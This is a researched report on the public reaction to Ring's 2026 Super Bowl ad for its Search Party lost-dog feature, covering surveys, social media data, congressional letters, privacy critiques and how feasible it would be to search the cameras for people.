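About 15 seconds in, the picture changes to an aerial view of a suburb. Creative Good's *It's time to get rid of networked cameras* (2026), a newsletter by a critic of the technology industry, reproduces the image. Blue circles showing the reach of the Ring cameras fill the whole neighborhood, and the words "Introducing Search Party" appear below. Ashour (2026), in *Surveillance At Your Front Door*, describes all the cameras on a block activating at once and finding Milo within seconds.

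This map made the search look more complete than it is. A real search uses saved clips from only some of the cameras, but in the ad every camera on the street seems to switch on and start looking. Some people kept that impression for months. In June, *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* (Kenney, 2026) still described the software as scanning "live feeds."

The ad did not mention that Ring had turned Search Party on by default. It also did not explain that a camera's owner decides whether to share a clip, which might have reassured people.

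Pogue puts the cost of the advertisement at $8 million. That is probably the going rate for the airtime rather than a figure from Ring's accounts, since Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) cites the trade magazine Adweek for the same price for any 30-second spot. Some advertisers paid up to $10 million. Even at $8 million, the spot cost about eight times what Ring had committed to equipping animal shelters with cameras.

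The game gave Ring a very large audience. YouGov surveyed 1,063 adult citizens over the next three days for *2026 Super Bowl and Halftime Show* (2026), and 24% said they had watched all of the game and another 34% some of it. The ad ran in the third quarter, so some of those who watched only part of the game will have missed it. Others had already seen it on YouTube, where Ring posted it on February 2.

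### How did viewers rate it?

Most people who rated the ad in consumer tests liked it. eMarketer's *The top three Super Bowl ads tapped into emotion and brand recognition* reports that it ranked first among the game's 66 ads in iSpot's survey of how much viewers enjoyed each one. It scored 755 on a scale from 1 to 950, compared with a Super Bowl norm of 641. Without a prompt, 83% of viewers could name Ring as the advertiser, compared with a norm of 74%.

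Ring's ad came sixth in *America's Favorite Super Bowl LX Ads*, a ranking by the market research firm System1, with 4.5 stars. The average ad got 2.7, and ads with a message about AI averaged 2.1. System1 records what people feel as they watch, including fear, anger and disgust, and converts the answers into a star rating. Happiness counts most towards the rating.

Ring did slightly less well in USA Today's Ad Meter, which ranks ads by viewers' votes. It tied for tenth, according to More About Advertising's *The big winners in a below par Super Bowl ad fest*. HarrisX (2026) ran another consumer ranking and named Ring's ad among the warm, family-centered ones that did best. *From AI to Americana* (2026), a review from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, praised the year's ads for promoting neighborliness and gave Ring's as an example.

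These results suggest that the ad did not horrify most people who saw it. System1's rating is the strongest evidence, because widespread fear or disgust would presumably have lowered it. But the tests measured first impressions of a short film about a lost dog, and many participants had probably not heard about the default setting or Ring's plan to work with Flock.

Some viewers still liked the idea after reading about the controversy. A Canadian dog owner who saw the ad while visiting the United States told Pogue it was "brilliant." Biometric Update's *Ring Super Bowl ad sparks backlash over AI camera surveillance* summarizes the case for the feature, which is that taking part is optional and the software only speeds up what neighbors already do when they share posts about lost pets. Sharing a clip is optional, but cameras are included in the search unless their owners opt out.

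### What did people post about Ring?

In the week after the game, nearly half of social media posts about Ring were negative and only 14% were positive, according to PeakMetrics, a company that monitors online conversation for brands. Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash* (2026) reported these figures, which are the most quoted evidence of a backlash.

PeakMetrics' *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm* gives a fuller breakdown. The company counted 82,688 mentions on Twitter (now X) and also tracked news coverage, Facebook and Reddit. It does not explain how it classified posts as positive or negative, or which of these sources its percentages cover.

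| Subject | Negative | Positive | Neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flock Safety | 61.4% | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| The Super Bowl ad | 24.4% | 35.2% | 40.4% |
| All mentions of Ring | 48.9% | 14.1% | 37.0% |

Mentions of the ad itself were more often positive than negative, which fits the viewer surveys. PeakMetrics concludes that the ad worked and attributes the negative balance almost entirely to discussion of Flock.

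PeakMetrics's own figures suggest a more complicated explanation. Flock's share of the conversation peaked at 40.2% on February 13, the highest daily share PeakMetrics reports, and 61.4% of Flock mentions were negative. Even if Flock's share had been that high throughout, its negative mentions would have made up only 24.7% of all mentions (0.402 × 61.4%). That is about half of the 48.9% that were negative, so the rest must have been about something else. Some probably came from people who were reacting to the ad and complained about surveillance without mentioning the Super Bowl. The figures for the ad also include posts from February 7, the day before most viewers saw it.

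Nearly half is also less unusual than it sounds. Meltwater, another monitoring company, found that nearly half of social media mentions of the game's AI ads overall were negative, according to PRNEWS's *PR Roundup*.

Discussion of Ring peaked on game day and again on February 10. PeakMetrics is inconsistent about which peak was higher, reporting 34,770 mentions for game day "and again two days later" but elsewhere calling February 10 the biggest day.

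The company traces the turn against Ring to EFF, which called Search Party a "surveillance nightmare." The dates don't fit this explanation very well, because EFF published its post on February 10, a day after Flock overtook the ad as a topic. EFF's phrase appeared in only 2.1% of mentions.

On February 10, investigators released doorbell camera video of a masked person at the Arizona home of Nancy Guthrie, an 84-year-old woman who had disappeared (Leib, 2026, *Safety and privacy for home security cameras like Ring and Nest*, ABC News). The video came from a Google Nest camera, but it may well have drawn more people into the argument about Ring.

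Bots do not seem to explain the hostility. PeakMetrics put Ring's bot rate at 6.2%, below the 9% to 16% typical of consumer brands around the Super Bowl, although the suspected bots got about 2.5 times as many retweets as other accounts. PeakMetrics also reported a "potential reach" of 154.7 billion for Ring, but this is nearly 19 times the world's population and so is not a useful measure of audience size.

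### What did people object to?

The most common objection was that a network able to find a dog could also find a person. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, raised it in *Three TV Commercials Show What's Wrong with Big Tech, Privacy, and AI* (2026), where he argued that companies often introduce a technology through a happy use and find unhappy ones later. Bill Budington, a technologist at EFF, told ABC News that Ring had meant the visuals to impress people, but that viewers found them "creepy". Quartz compared the ad to a Rorschach test, in which some viewers saw comfort and others saw control.

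Some critics had no history of campaigning about privacy. WeRateDogs, a popular social media account that rates photos of dogs, posted a video in which its owner said the ad "uses dogs to manufacture consent for mass surveillance." Five days after the game, the video had 300,000 views on YouTube and 1.5 million on Instagram, according to *We’ve found the dog... but lost our privacy* (Makusha, 2026). The owner recommended microchips and local Facebook groups as better ways to get a dog back.

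Wyze, which sells competing cameras, parodied the ad to point out that people can buy a camera that stores video on a memory card inside the device instead of on a company's servers. Pogue enjoyed the parody but noted that a burglar who steals such a camera also gets the recordings.

### Why did immigration enforcement matter?

Pogue doubts that Search Party would have looked like mass government surveillance a couple of years earlier. By February 2026, he writes, Americans had watched government forces break into homes without warrants, track people with face recognition and shoot US citizens. Many viewers thought first of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

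Sharareh Drury, an Iranian American journalist, was watching the game with her family in Irvine, California. When the ad ended, she told her father, "This isn't about dogs, this is about catching people." According to Ashour, Drury had had home cameras ever since living through a kidnapping as a teenager, and she had a Ring camera on her front door. After the ad, she wondered whether to take it down.

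Ring's planned link with Flock made these fears more specific. ICE had reportedly been getting data from Flock's license plate readers by asking local police for it, and some cities had postponed or cancelled their contracts as a result. Flock says that it has no contract with ICE and gives the agency no direct access. The link with Ring would have helped police collect footage that owners volunteered, so people could imagine video from their porches reaching immigration agents.

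Ring and Flock dropped their plan to share video before exchanging any, but many people didn't know this. Pogue quotes a Reddit user who asserted that Ring shares data with Flock and that Flock sells it to ICE.

Siminoff told Pogue that Ring has no relationship with ICE and has never given it data. His answer is clear about the company's own dealings, but it doesn't cover video that owners give to local police, who may pass it on to ICE.

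PeakMetrics published no separate count of posts about ICE, so its figures can't show how much of the anger was about immigration. Concern about ICE helps explain why a feature Ring announced in September caused so much more alarm in February. The size of the Super Bowl audience and the map in the advertisement probably contributed too.

### Did people get rid of their cameras?

Many people said they would boycott Ring or cancel their service. PeakMetrics found boycott or cancellation language in 17.1% of relevant mentions. One widely shared thread included advice to "throw your ring camera in the trash," cancel Spotify and avoid Starbucks. Reddit users said they were asking Amazon for refunds, and some customers posted about destroying their cameras. A woman in Seattle filmed herself taking hers down and giving it the finger.

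These numbers are small next to Ring's customer base. Applied to all 82,688 Twitter mentions, 17.1% is about 14,000 posts, many of them retweets. Even if each post had come from a different owner who then removed a camera, Ring would have lost less than 0.1% of a network of 20 million, a low estimate of its size. However, owners can also leave without posting about it.

Other figures show little sign that owners acted on their vows. Kenney wrote in June that there was "no evidence of a mass exodus yet," though owners were still sharing videos about their cameras. Ring has also sold well during bad publicity before. In 2019 it reported record sales in the same month that news outlets reported that hackers were breaking into its cameras.

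The best survey taken after the ad is Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), which covered 2,183 adults between April 10 and 20. It found that 41% had a video doorbell at home, up from 33% in July 2023. The survey had no question about brands, so it cannot show whether Ring lost customers to its competitors. And because the two readings are almost three years apart, total ownership could have dipped after February without the figures showing it.

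In the same survey, 57% of owners of connected devices said they were somewhat or very concerned about the information these devices collect, compared with 54% in 2023. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Rainey Center's *How Recent Admissions Prove That We are Living in George Orwell's 1984* (2026) criticizes Search Party and presents a poll of voters from March, but neither question was about the feature. The results it gives concern Chinese access to camera data. For example, 72% of voters worried that China uses data from American cameras to develop AI. These results are little help in judging what voters thought of a search for lost dogs.

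Organized protest continued into the fall. Fight for the Future advised everyone in the United States to turn off their Ring cameras for Halloween 2026 to avoid helping ICE, since children and parents would be going from door to door. The group offered a printable door hanger to leave for neighbors with Ring cameras. It preferred that people get rid of the cameras altogether, but asked anyone not ready to do that to turn on end-to-end encryption.

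This campaign seems to predate the Super Bowl ad, since its artwork dates from October 2025, the month Ring announced the Flock plan. The ad gave the group a well-known example to use. On its 2026 page, the group also praises Ring's new encryption scheme as "a big security improvement" and a victory for the people who had campaigned for one.

### What did Markey ask Amazon to do?

After the ad, Senator Markey posted that it was "definitely not about dogs" but about mass surveillance. He had been questioning Amazon about Ring for more than six years. Senator Markey's office (2026) lists two letters in 2019, another in 2022 and one in October 2025.

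On February 11, Markey (2026) wrote to Andrew Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and summed up the public's message as "Get this creepy technology away from our homes." His main demand, however, was that Amazon discontinue Familiar Faces, a separate, optional Ring feature that uses face recognition to name people the camera owner has tagged. Ring had introduced it the year before, and Markey pointed out that the ad did not mention it.

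The letter also set out what Amazon had told him in November 2025:

- Camera owners choose whether to use Familiar Faces, but the people whose faces it scans have no comparable way to consent.
- Owners may keep face scans and other biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify a person) indefinitely.
- People who want their data deleted have to ask each camera owner separately.
- The number of law enforcement agencies on the Neighbors Public Safety Service, through which public agencies communicate with people on Neighbors, had grown from 2,161 in 2022 to 2,723, a rise of 26%.

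These disclosures are more useful than Markey's claim about public opinion. He wrote that the public had shown its "overwhelming opposition" to the technology, and cited a HuffPost article about social media users. The viewer surveys don't support "overwhelming." Vocal opposition online is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks, though his complaint about consent doesn't depend on how many people share it.

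### What did Krishnamoorthi ask Ring?

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on a House oversight subcommittee, wrote to Ring on February 26. Because Republicans held the majority, he could ask for documents but could not force Ring to produce them.

Congressman Krishnamoorthi's office's *Krishnamoorthi Raises Alarm Over Ring’s New AI “Search Party” Feature* (2026) lists seven requests, with a deadline of March 12:

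1. How Ring's devices collect, classify and track recordings, including for Search Party.
2. How Ring determines what personal information its cameras store, and whether it uses that information to train AI models.
3. Ring's policies on storing footage and giving police and others access to it, including whether it requires a warrant.
4. Documents about using Search Party or other camera features to identify people, or about their potential to do so.
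5. What footage and data Ring shares with Flock, and what Flock may do with them.
6. How Ring responds to requests from immigration authorities, postal inspectors and other law enforcement agencies.
7. Any contracts or agreements between Ring and federal or other law enforcement agencies.

Ring had already said publicly that no customer videos ever went to Flock, and Siminoff had denied any relationship with ICE. The request for internal documents about identifying people went beyond these statements, because the documents could show what Ring had considered doing as well as what it was doing at the time.

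Krishnamoorthi's description of the feature was partly right. Ring had turned it on by default, and he counted six steps to turn it off. But he also wrote that the cameras are "constantly recording," which only some wired models can do. He invoked the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A private company's search for a dog does not obviously raise that issue unless police become involved.

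### Was the anger bipartisan?

People on the right criticized the ad, but there is little evidence of a bipartisan political response. AllSides' *Ring Doorbell Commercial For New AI Surveillance Tool Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) compared how outlets of different leanings covered the story. The Federalist, a conservative magazine, wrote that "we live in a surveillance state" and attacked Americans for their ignorance about the gadgets they buy, though its main subject was the Guthrie video. The Daily Wire, also conservative, collected hostile comments about the ad, including one comparing Ring's cameras to a dystopian thriller. It also quoted people who dismissed the concern, saying surveillance is already everywhere.

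Fox News was more sympathetic, focusing on how the feature helps find lost animals and mentioning privacy briefly at the end. Conservative media were thus divided, while the two members of Congress who pressed Amazon and Ring by letter were both Democrats.

*The “Search Party” Backfire* argues that the ad set off a bipartisan response in Minnesota, where state senators Erin Maye Quade, a Democrat, and Eric Lucero, a Republican, led a package of five technology bills. The two did work together, but the article's notes cite all five as bills from 2025, before the ad aired. The ad therefore can't have prompted the bills, though it may have drawn some attention to them in March 2026.

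### How did Ring defend the advertisement?

Two days after the game, Siminoff told ABC News that he "didn't expect the reaction" but understood the concerns, and that Ring had made privacy its top priority in building the service. He told Fox Business that the Guthrie video showed why cameras like these matter, and that police need a warrant to get footage from Ring. He was more precise with Pogue the following week, adding that Ring may also give police video in a life-or-death emergency.

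By then Siminoff was in New York for a round of interviews, including one with The New York Times, on what Pogue called "a sort of apology/explanation tour." He explained more than he apologized, describing the reaction as "definitely an overreaction" by people who didn't necessarily know how the feature worked, and stressing that camera owners decide what to share. A Ring spokesperson, Yassi Yarger, made the same point to Axios and added that Search Party "doesn't process human biometrics or track people."

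Siminoff also argued that Ring had been open about the feature. It had announced Search Party in September and sent several emails about it to tens of millions of customers. "We were banging pots outside of our window on this!" he told Pogue, and he said nobody had objected then. He attributed the later backlash to the ad catching people's imagination at a time when they are scared of AI.

He is right that Ring did not hide the feature, but wrong that nobody had objected, since The Verge's reviewer had criticized the default setting in the fall of 2025. Few people read every email from the company that made their doorbell, so a lack of complaints could also mean that most customers hadn't noticed.

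Privacy groups remained critical of Ring. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, told The Guardian that Ring was "just trying to protect its bottom line," according to EPIC's *The problem with doorbell cams* (2026). Scott expected Ring to keep expanding its surveillance capabilities unless federal law stopped it.

Siminoff conceded one mistake, the map, telling Pogue, "I would've changed that part." He would have used those seconds to explain that a Ring customer gets an alert and chooses whether to contact the dog's owner. That would have corrected the impression that Ring shares footage without asking, but it would still have left out the default setting. Siminoff said he had no intention of shutting Search Party down.

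## Is Ring the largest civilian surveillance system in America?

Ring probably has the largest network of privately owned cameras in the United States. Flock has far fewer cameras, but police can search them much more easily. The claim that Ring is the "largest civilian surveillance network" dates from 2021, and a 2026 news article attributed a version of it to EFF, apparently by mistake. EFF's own argument in February 2026 was about what Ring might build next and didn't depend on Ring's size.

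### What did EFF argue?

EFF published its post on February 10, two days after the Super Bowl. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ring's cameras already film the street, and their microphones pick up sound from it.
2. Search Party lets Ring scan footage from many of a neighborhood's cameras at once.
3. Familiar Faces already recognizes people.
4. Ring has a record of privacy failures, including the staff access behind the FTC case, and of close work with police.
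5. Ring may therefore combine face recognition with neighborhood searches, and people should object now.

The first three steps describe products that exist, but Ring would have to change both features to reach the fifth. Ring spokesperson Emma Daniels told The Verge that face recognition is separate from Search Party and works within each customer's account, with no sharing between accounts. Ingram notes in *Building the Panopticon* that Daniels avoided the question of whether Search Party could be used to recognize people.

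EFF expects the change mostly because of Ring's record, but some of that evidence is weaker than the post suggests. EFF lists Flock as a partner, but Ring cancelled the planned partnership two days later. EFF also says Ring gave police "warrantless access" to footage until 2024, which blurs the difference between asking owners for a video and getting it without their permission. Still, Ring brought back police requests after closing the earlier tool, so EFF had good grounds to doubt that today's limits are permanent.

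### Where did the "largest" claim come from?

Lauren Bridges, then a PhD candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, made the claim in a Guardian opinion piece in May 2021. InsideHook's *Amazon’s Ring Is Basically a Giant Civilian Surveillance Network* quotes her calling Ring part of the "largest civilian surveillance network the U.S. has ever seen." Her main concern was that Ring extended police reach onto private property. About one in ten US police departments could then request footage through Ring's system, and she estimated that they had made 22,000 requests in a year.

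In 2026 the technology site Futurism attributed a similar phrase to EFF. Wilkins wrote in *All These Ring Cameras Are Creating a “Surveillance Nightmare,” Critics Say* that EFF was calling Ring's doorbells the largest civilian surveillance "panopticon" in American history. EFF's February 10 post contains neither that phrase nor the word "panopticon", and EFF does not appear to have published the phrase elsewhere. Wilkins put quotation marks around EFF's "surveillance nightmare" but not around the longer phrase, so the longer phrase may be a paraphrase that picked up Bridges's wording.

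"Civilian" in both versions could mean that civilians own the cameras or that the cameras watch civilians. The case that Ring is the largest is much stronger in the first sense.

### Is Ring a panopticon?

The panopticon was a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells formed a ring around a central tower, from which a guard could see into all of them. The prisoners could not see the guard, so they never knew when he was looking and had to behave as if he always was. This allowed a few guards to control a large prison.

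The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the design famous again in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He used it as a model of how schools, factories, hospitals and other institutions control people. Someone who might be watched at any moment starts to police their own behavior, so it matters little whether anyone is in the tower.

*Seeing Like a Doorbell*, Ng's essay in the architecture journal The Avery Review, calls Ring a "distributed panopticon tethered to its private cloud." Bentham's panopticon was a prison that one guard could watch from a central tower, whereas Ring has millions of watchers. Each owner sees only their own cameras' footage and may be recorded when walking past other people's. The cloud most resembles Bentham's tower because only Ring can run one search across recordings from many homes, for now only for dogs.

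The comparison best fits people on the sidewalk. They may notice a doorbell, but they cannot tell whether it is recording, who will watch the clip or whether Ring's software will search it. A doorbell may be filming even when it has detected no motion. A feature called Pre-Roll constantly stores and overwrites four to six seconds of low-quality video, so a clip can begin before the event that triggered it.

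Foucault's claim that surveillance makes people police themselves is harder to apply to doorbell cameras. If it held, the cameras should deter thieves, but the evidence that they do is poor. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *The Spy Next Door* (2021) notes that Amazon credited a Ring pilot with cutting crime in one Los Angeles neighborhood by 55%. A follow-up study found a much smaller drop, and robberies rose sharply the next year. The report also cites an investigation of 40 police departments in eight states that found no evidence that Ring had reduced crime.

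Delivery workers are a better example of people who change their behavior because of the cameras. Ng cites 2022 interviews in which Aiha Nguyen and Eve Zelickson found that home monitoring is also workplace monitoring. Some customers have told drivers to dance for the camera before leaving a package. A driver who could lose work over a complaint has good reason to act as if someone is watching through every doorbell camera.

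Ingram argues that Ring, Flock, Google's stored video and the databases used by immigration authorities may each seem uncontroversial, but that together they form a panopticon with the government as the watcher. This is a reasonable worry about where surveillance is heading, but it goes too far as a description of Ring in 2026. It depends on data moving between these systems, and Ring and Flock never exchanged any customer video.

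### How does Ring compare with Flock?

Flock is the most useful comparison because both its critics and the company have published camera counts. Figures for other American networks are scarce.

Ring has far more cameras than Flock. Ring's figure of more than 100 million is worldwide, but a 2023 Politico report, cited by Feet in 2 Worlds, estimated that 10 million American households had Ring cameras. Flock told The Washington Post in August 2026 that it operated more than 120,000 cameras, according to Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian group that tracks cancelled Flock contracts. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the company, puts the number in service at 123,638. Even if each of those 10 million households had only one Ring camera, Ring would have about 80 times as many as Flock.

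Ring also covers residential streets more densely. In 2019 reporters found that posts on Neighbors carried hidden coordinates and used them to map cameras in 15 cities. Gizmodo's *Ring’s Hidden Data Let Us Map Amazon’s Sprawling Home Surveillance Network* reports 5,016 cameras in nine square miles of Los Angeles, or about 560 per square mile. In Washington, DC, students walking from one school to a soccer field less than a mile away passed at least 13 cameras. These counts include only cameras whose owners had shared footage on Neighbors in the previous 500 days, so the true density was higher.

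Flock's cameras are spread far more thinly, but the company reported roughly 20 billion license plate scans a month, which works out to about 5,500 per camera per day.

Flock is well ahead of Ring on central search. Fortune (2026) reported in August that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search Flock's data across jurisdictions, and Search Party gives police no comparable ability. Ingram mentions a Texas officer who searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion.

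Police access to Ring's video is also narrower, since officers generally need the owner's agreement, a warrant or an emergency. Posts on Ring's Neighbors app reach them much more easily. The Markup's *Accidental Spies* (2023) reports that the app automatically emailed posts to Los Angeles police officers who had signed up for alerts. Over about two years they received more than 13,000 different posts, including one about a missing Yorkshire terrier. The Markup contacted 24 people whose posts had gone to the police, and none of the three who answered had known that police received them. One called it "not cool," but another, who had ten Ring cameras, was delighted.

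Bridges's claim is therefore plausible if it means that civilians own more Ring cameras than any other kind. But Flock is more powerful for following a particular person from place to place, even though it has roughly 1% as many cameras.

### Why object to cameras that film public streets?

In Gizmodo's 2019 investigation, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) answered technology companies' long-standing argument that a street camera shows only what any passerby could see. The ACLU has defended public photography, and Stanley accepted that anyone may photograph a stranger on Main Street, but he argued that "persistence matters." He considered pervasive cameras the "functional equivalent" of a police officer following someone around the clock, which would lead most people to seek a restraining order.

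That comparison was exaggerated for Ring in 2019, because someone would have had to collect clips from dozens of owners to reconstruct one walk. AI makes it more realistic, since software can search recordings that nobody would have time to watch. Stanley warned that the public may not understand how powerful central video databases have become, the San Antonio Observer reported.

EPIC's Jeramie Scott was more concerned with Ring's incentives, and he expected the company to keep expanding unless the federal government set new limits. Chris Gilliard, a privacy scholar, told 404 Media that the Super Bowl ad tried to "put a cuddly face" on networked surveillance by a company with close ties to the police. He has also argued for years that the harm is unequal, and he told Consumer Reports, in a comment Wilkins quotes, that surveillance will "fall earliest and most often on the marginalized."

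### Who gets reported as suspicious on Neighbors?

Research on Neighbors gives Gilliard's second objection some support, though most of it is old and much of it concerns Los Angeles.

Vice's *Amazon’s Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops* reviewed more than 100 posts from around Brooklyn in the winter of 2018–19 and found that most of the people reported as "suspicious" were people of color. One video of six young people climbing a stairwell was titled "6 gang members going to the roofs." Ring removed it from its app after the reporters asked about it. The review was small and had no count of who normally walked past the cameras, so it cannot show how much of the imbalance came from bias.

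*The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (2022), by Calacci, Shen and Pentland, is stronger evidence. The researchers analyzed public posts from across the country, studied Los Angeles more closely, and ran a survey experiment. They found that users framed the people in their videos as criminal and suspicious, and that a neighborhood's racial makeup significantly affected how much its residents posted. They also found "some evidence" of racial gatekeeping, meaning that residents used the app to police who belonged, particularly in white neighborhoods next to non-white ones. According to Ng, strangers knocking on doors were the second most common topic in the posts they studied, after package theft.

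The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023) examined what the app sent to the Los Angeles police. Ring had told the department that it would receive only posts classified as crime. Reporters read a random sample of 1,000 alerts and found that more than 30% described no crime. Theft accounted for 38% of the sample, suspicious behavior for 16%, and lost people or pets for 2%.

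The Markup also compared posting rates with income and crime. Residents of the richer parts of Los Angeles made 3.5 posts per 1,000 people in 2019, against 0.5 in the poorest. The poorest areas had 8.7 reported simple assaults per 1,000 people and the richest had 2.4, while thefts from cars showed no clear link to income. Police reading these posts would therefore see more from areas with less violence. Some of the gap in posting may reflect who can afford a camera.

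Los Angeles was not typical, however. Of the 25 cities The Markup examined, only four had significantly more posts per resident in richer neighborhoods. Thirteen showed no significant relationship, and in five, poorer neighborhoods posted more.

Ring says it does not tolerate racial profiling. It told The Markup that moderators review posts before publication and that the app prompts users to check their posts for bias. In 2021 it changed its guidelines to require that posts describe actions users have seen or recorded, not just people they find suspicious. Vice's review and the posts that Calacci and colleagues collected all predate that change, so they cannot show whether it worked.

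Using software to judge the footage might not remove the bias. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave three AI models 928 Ring videos and asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human reviewers had labeled 39% of the videos as thefts or break-ins. Google's Gemini 1.0 recommended calling the police in 46% of its answers but never gave a clear "yes" when asked whether a crime was happening.

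The models' advice varied with the racial makeup of the neighborhood, which the prompts had not mentioned, but not with the skin tone of the person in the video. All three models are now long out of date, and Search Party makes no such judgments about people. The experiment is still a useful warning for any company that wants AI to pick out suspicious visitors, because a check for skin-tone bias alone would have missed the problem.

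### Does owners' control answer the critics?

Ring's main answer is that it sells separate cameras to separate people, who each decide what to do with their video. In a letter to Markey, Amazon (2025) wrote that its protections "put customers in control." Ring also denies that its cameras are part of a mass surveillance tool, according to Briefly's *After Search Party backlash, Ring is still avoiding the bigger questions*, a summary of an article in The Verge. Android Authority thought Ring almost certainly had no plans for mass surveillance in the near future, but added that a company with such plans would be unlikely to announce them.

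Owners' control over sharing is a major difference from Flock, whose police customers can search one another's cameras without asking a homeowner. That control gives less protection to the people in the videos. Ángel Díaz, then a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, pointed out to Gizmodo that these people are not Ring's users, so promises about users' choices don't cover them.

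Owners also have little say in what the network as a whole does. Ring turned on its search for dogs by default, and it could do the same with a search for something else.

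## Could the same cameras search for a person?

Ring could probably build a search for people from parts it already has. The search would work well for some people, such as a visitor who stood at a front door this afternoon, and poorly for others, such as a pedestrian who crossed the street last month.

Ring says that Search Party does not process human biometrics or track people, which describes what the software does now. Markey was writing about what it could do when he claimed in February that the technology "can just as easily search for and identify individual humans." Whether "just as easily" is fair depends on whether the software would recognize a person by face, by clothing and body shape, or from a written description.

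### Searching by face

A face search starts with a picture of the person. Software finds the face in it and computes an embedding, often called a faceprint, then does the same for each face in the recordings. If two faceprints are similar enough to pass a threshold, the software reports a match. If one of them is already linked to a name, the match identifies the person.

Recognizing faces in clear photographs is close to a solved problem. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a standard test collection, is "saturated at near-perfect accuracy," according to *TransFIRA* (2025), a paper on judging whether a face picture is good enough to recognize.

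Faces are much harder to recognize in security footage than in clear photos. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) presents a model for blurred and distant faces. The model ranked the right person first 76.2% of the time on TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution pictures, and 73.1% of the time on BRIAR, which involved matching surveillance clips to clear photos of 615 people.

The score fell to 44.8% in a test that compared surveillance video with other surveillance video from IJB-S, a collection the model had not trained on. With a threshold that let only 1% of searches for absent people produce a false match, the model found about 15% of the people who were present.

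The BRIAR results give a rough idea of how a neighborhood face search would perform. Take the earlier example of 200 cameras with 20 sightings each, but of people instead of dogs, and suppose that the missing person passes one camera:

| False-match rate | Wrong alerts | Chance of recognizing the person |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 40 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 42% |

At the strictest threshold, camera owners would get almost no wrong alerts, but the software would probably miss the person. A doorbell should do better with a visitor on the porch, because the BRIAR dataset includes footage shot from up to about a kilometer away, according to *GaitFace* (2026).

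Ring's face recognition has a short range, and many sidewalks are farther from the door than that. Ring's help page, *Familiar Faces*, gives 9 to 13 feet for its sharper 2K and 4K cameras and about 6 feet for 1080p models. Blink, Amazon's other camera brand, recommends up to 10 feet in *AI Feature*.

Ring also warns that masks, sunglasses, poor light and fast movement cause errors, and that recognition works best when people walk straight toward the camera. Someone passing on the sidewalk is usually too far away and moving across the picture, so the feature currently recognizes mostly people who come to the door. But sharper cameras have a longer range, which suggests that the feature will reach farther as owners replace older cameras.

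### Searching by clothing and body shape

Person re-identification software can search for someone without seeing their face. It starts with a picture of the person's whole body from one camera and computes an embedding that reflects their clothes, build and anything they carry. It then ranks people in other cameras' footage by how similar they look. The resulting list shows possible sightings but doesn't give the person's name.

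This works very well while people wear the same clothes. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a model that ranked the right person first 96.5% of the time on Market-1501 and 86.8% on MSMT17, two standard image collections. As in the dog tests, the collection always included the right match.

Recognizing a person across cameras is much harder when they change clothes. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) trained a model to rely less on clothing, using pictures of the same people in very different outfits alongside strangers who looked like them. On PRCC, a set of pictures of 221 people from three cameras, the model ranked the right person first 100% of the time when people wore the same clothes, but only 74.5% of the time when they had changed. Its best score on LTCC, another set with clothing changes, was 60.9%.

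DeepChange is the closest of these tests to a neighborhood camera network. It contains 178,407 pictures of 1,121 people, taken by 17 outdoor cameras in a real surveillance system, according to *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026). The model from Nir and colleagues ranked a picture of the right person first 66.8% of the time, but its mean average precision, which measures how highly it ranks all of a person's pictures, was only 27.7%. A search like this would often find one sighting of a person but miss much of their route.

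Changes in lighting can also cause false matches. *Thinking Before Matching* shows an older model failing this way under a severe change, with the dark silhouette of a different person on a bicycle as its top match. Many home cameras switch to infrared at night, which removes most of the color from clothes in the footage.

These limits would matter less in a search as short as a typical Search Party, because a child who wandered off after lunch is probably still wearing the same shirt. Someone police are looking for a week later has probably changed clothes, and a person trying to avoid the cameras can take off a jacket.

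The search would take little computing power. The model from Nir and colleagues processed about 330 pictures a second on one graphics processor, so it could compute embeddings for 4,000 sightings, with one picture each, in about 12 seconds.

Google's Nest cameras already use body size and clothing color to help recognize familiar people whose faces aren't visible, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. This is much easier than finding a stranger, since a household has only a few regular visitors.

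### Searching by written description

A search can also start from a written description instead of a picture. Engineers train a model on captioned images until a sentence and a matching picture produce similar embeddings. The software then ranks recordings by how well they fit a description such as "man with a gray beard and a blue backpack." It can't identify the man, and it will also find other men who fit the description.

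Researchers make the task hard by adding many similar-looking people. *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval* (2026) uses a test with 1,978 descriptions and 36,773 pictures. Distractors from real surveillance footage make up 34,795 of the pictures, and the rest are targets, one per description. *ICON* (2026) uses whole scenes, including some from several cameras on a campus, so the software has to find each person in the picture before comparing them with the text.

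Ring already sells a search by description, now called Video Search. An owner types up to 200 characters, and the software searches the motion recordings from that owner's cameras. Ring introduced the feature as a beta test in November 2024, and Tom's Guide's *I just tried Ring's new AI Smart Video Search feature* gave "a person in a red hoodie" as an example search.

Ring's *Getting started with Video Search* lists people among the subjects that give the most accurate results, but warns that searches for "specific people or characteristics" may find nothing. Presumably the software is better at finding any person with a package than one particular person. Small or fast-moving objects and vague wording also cause failures. Ring uses filters to block offensive or harmful searches.

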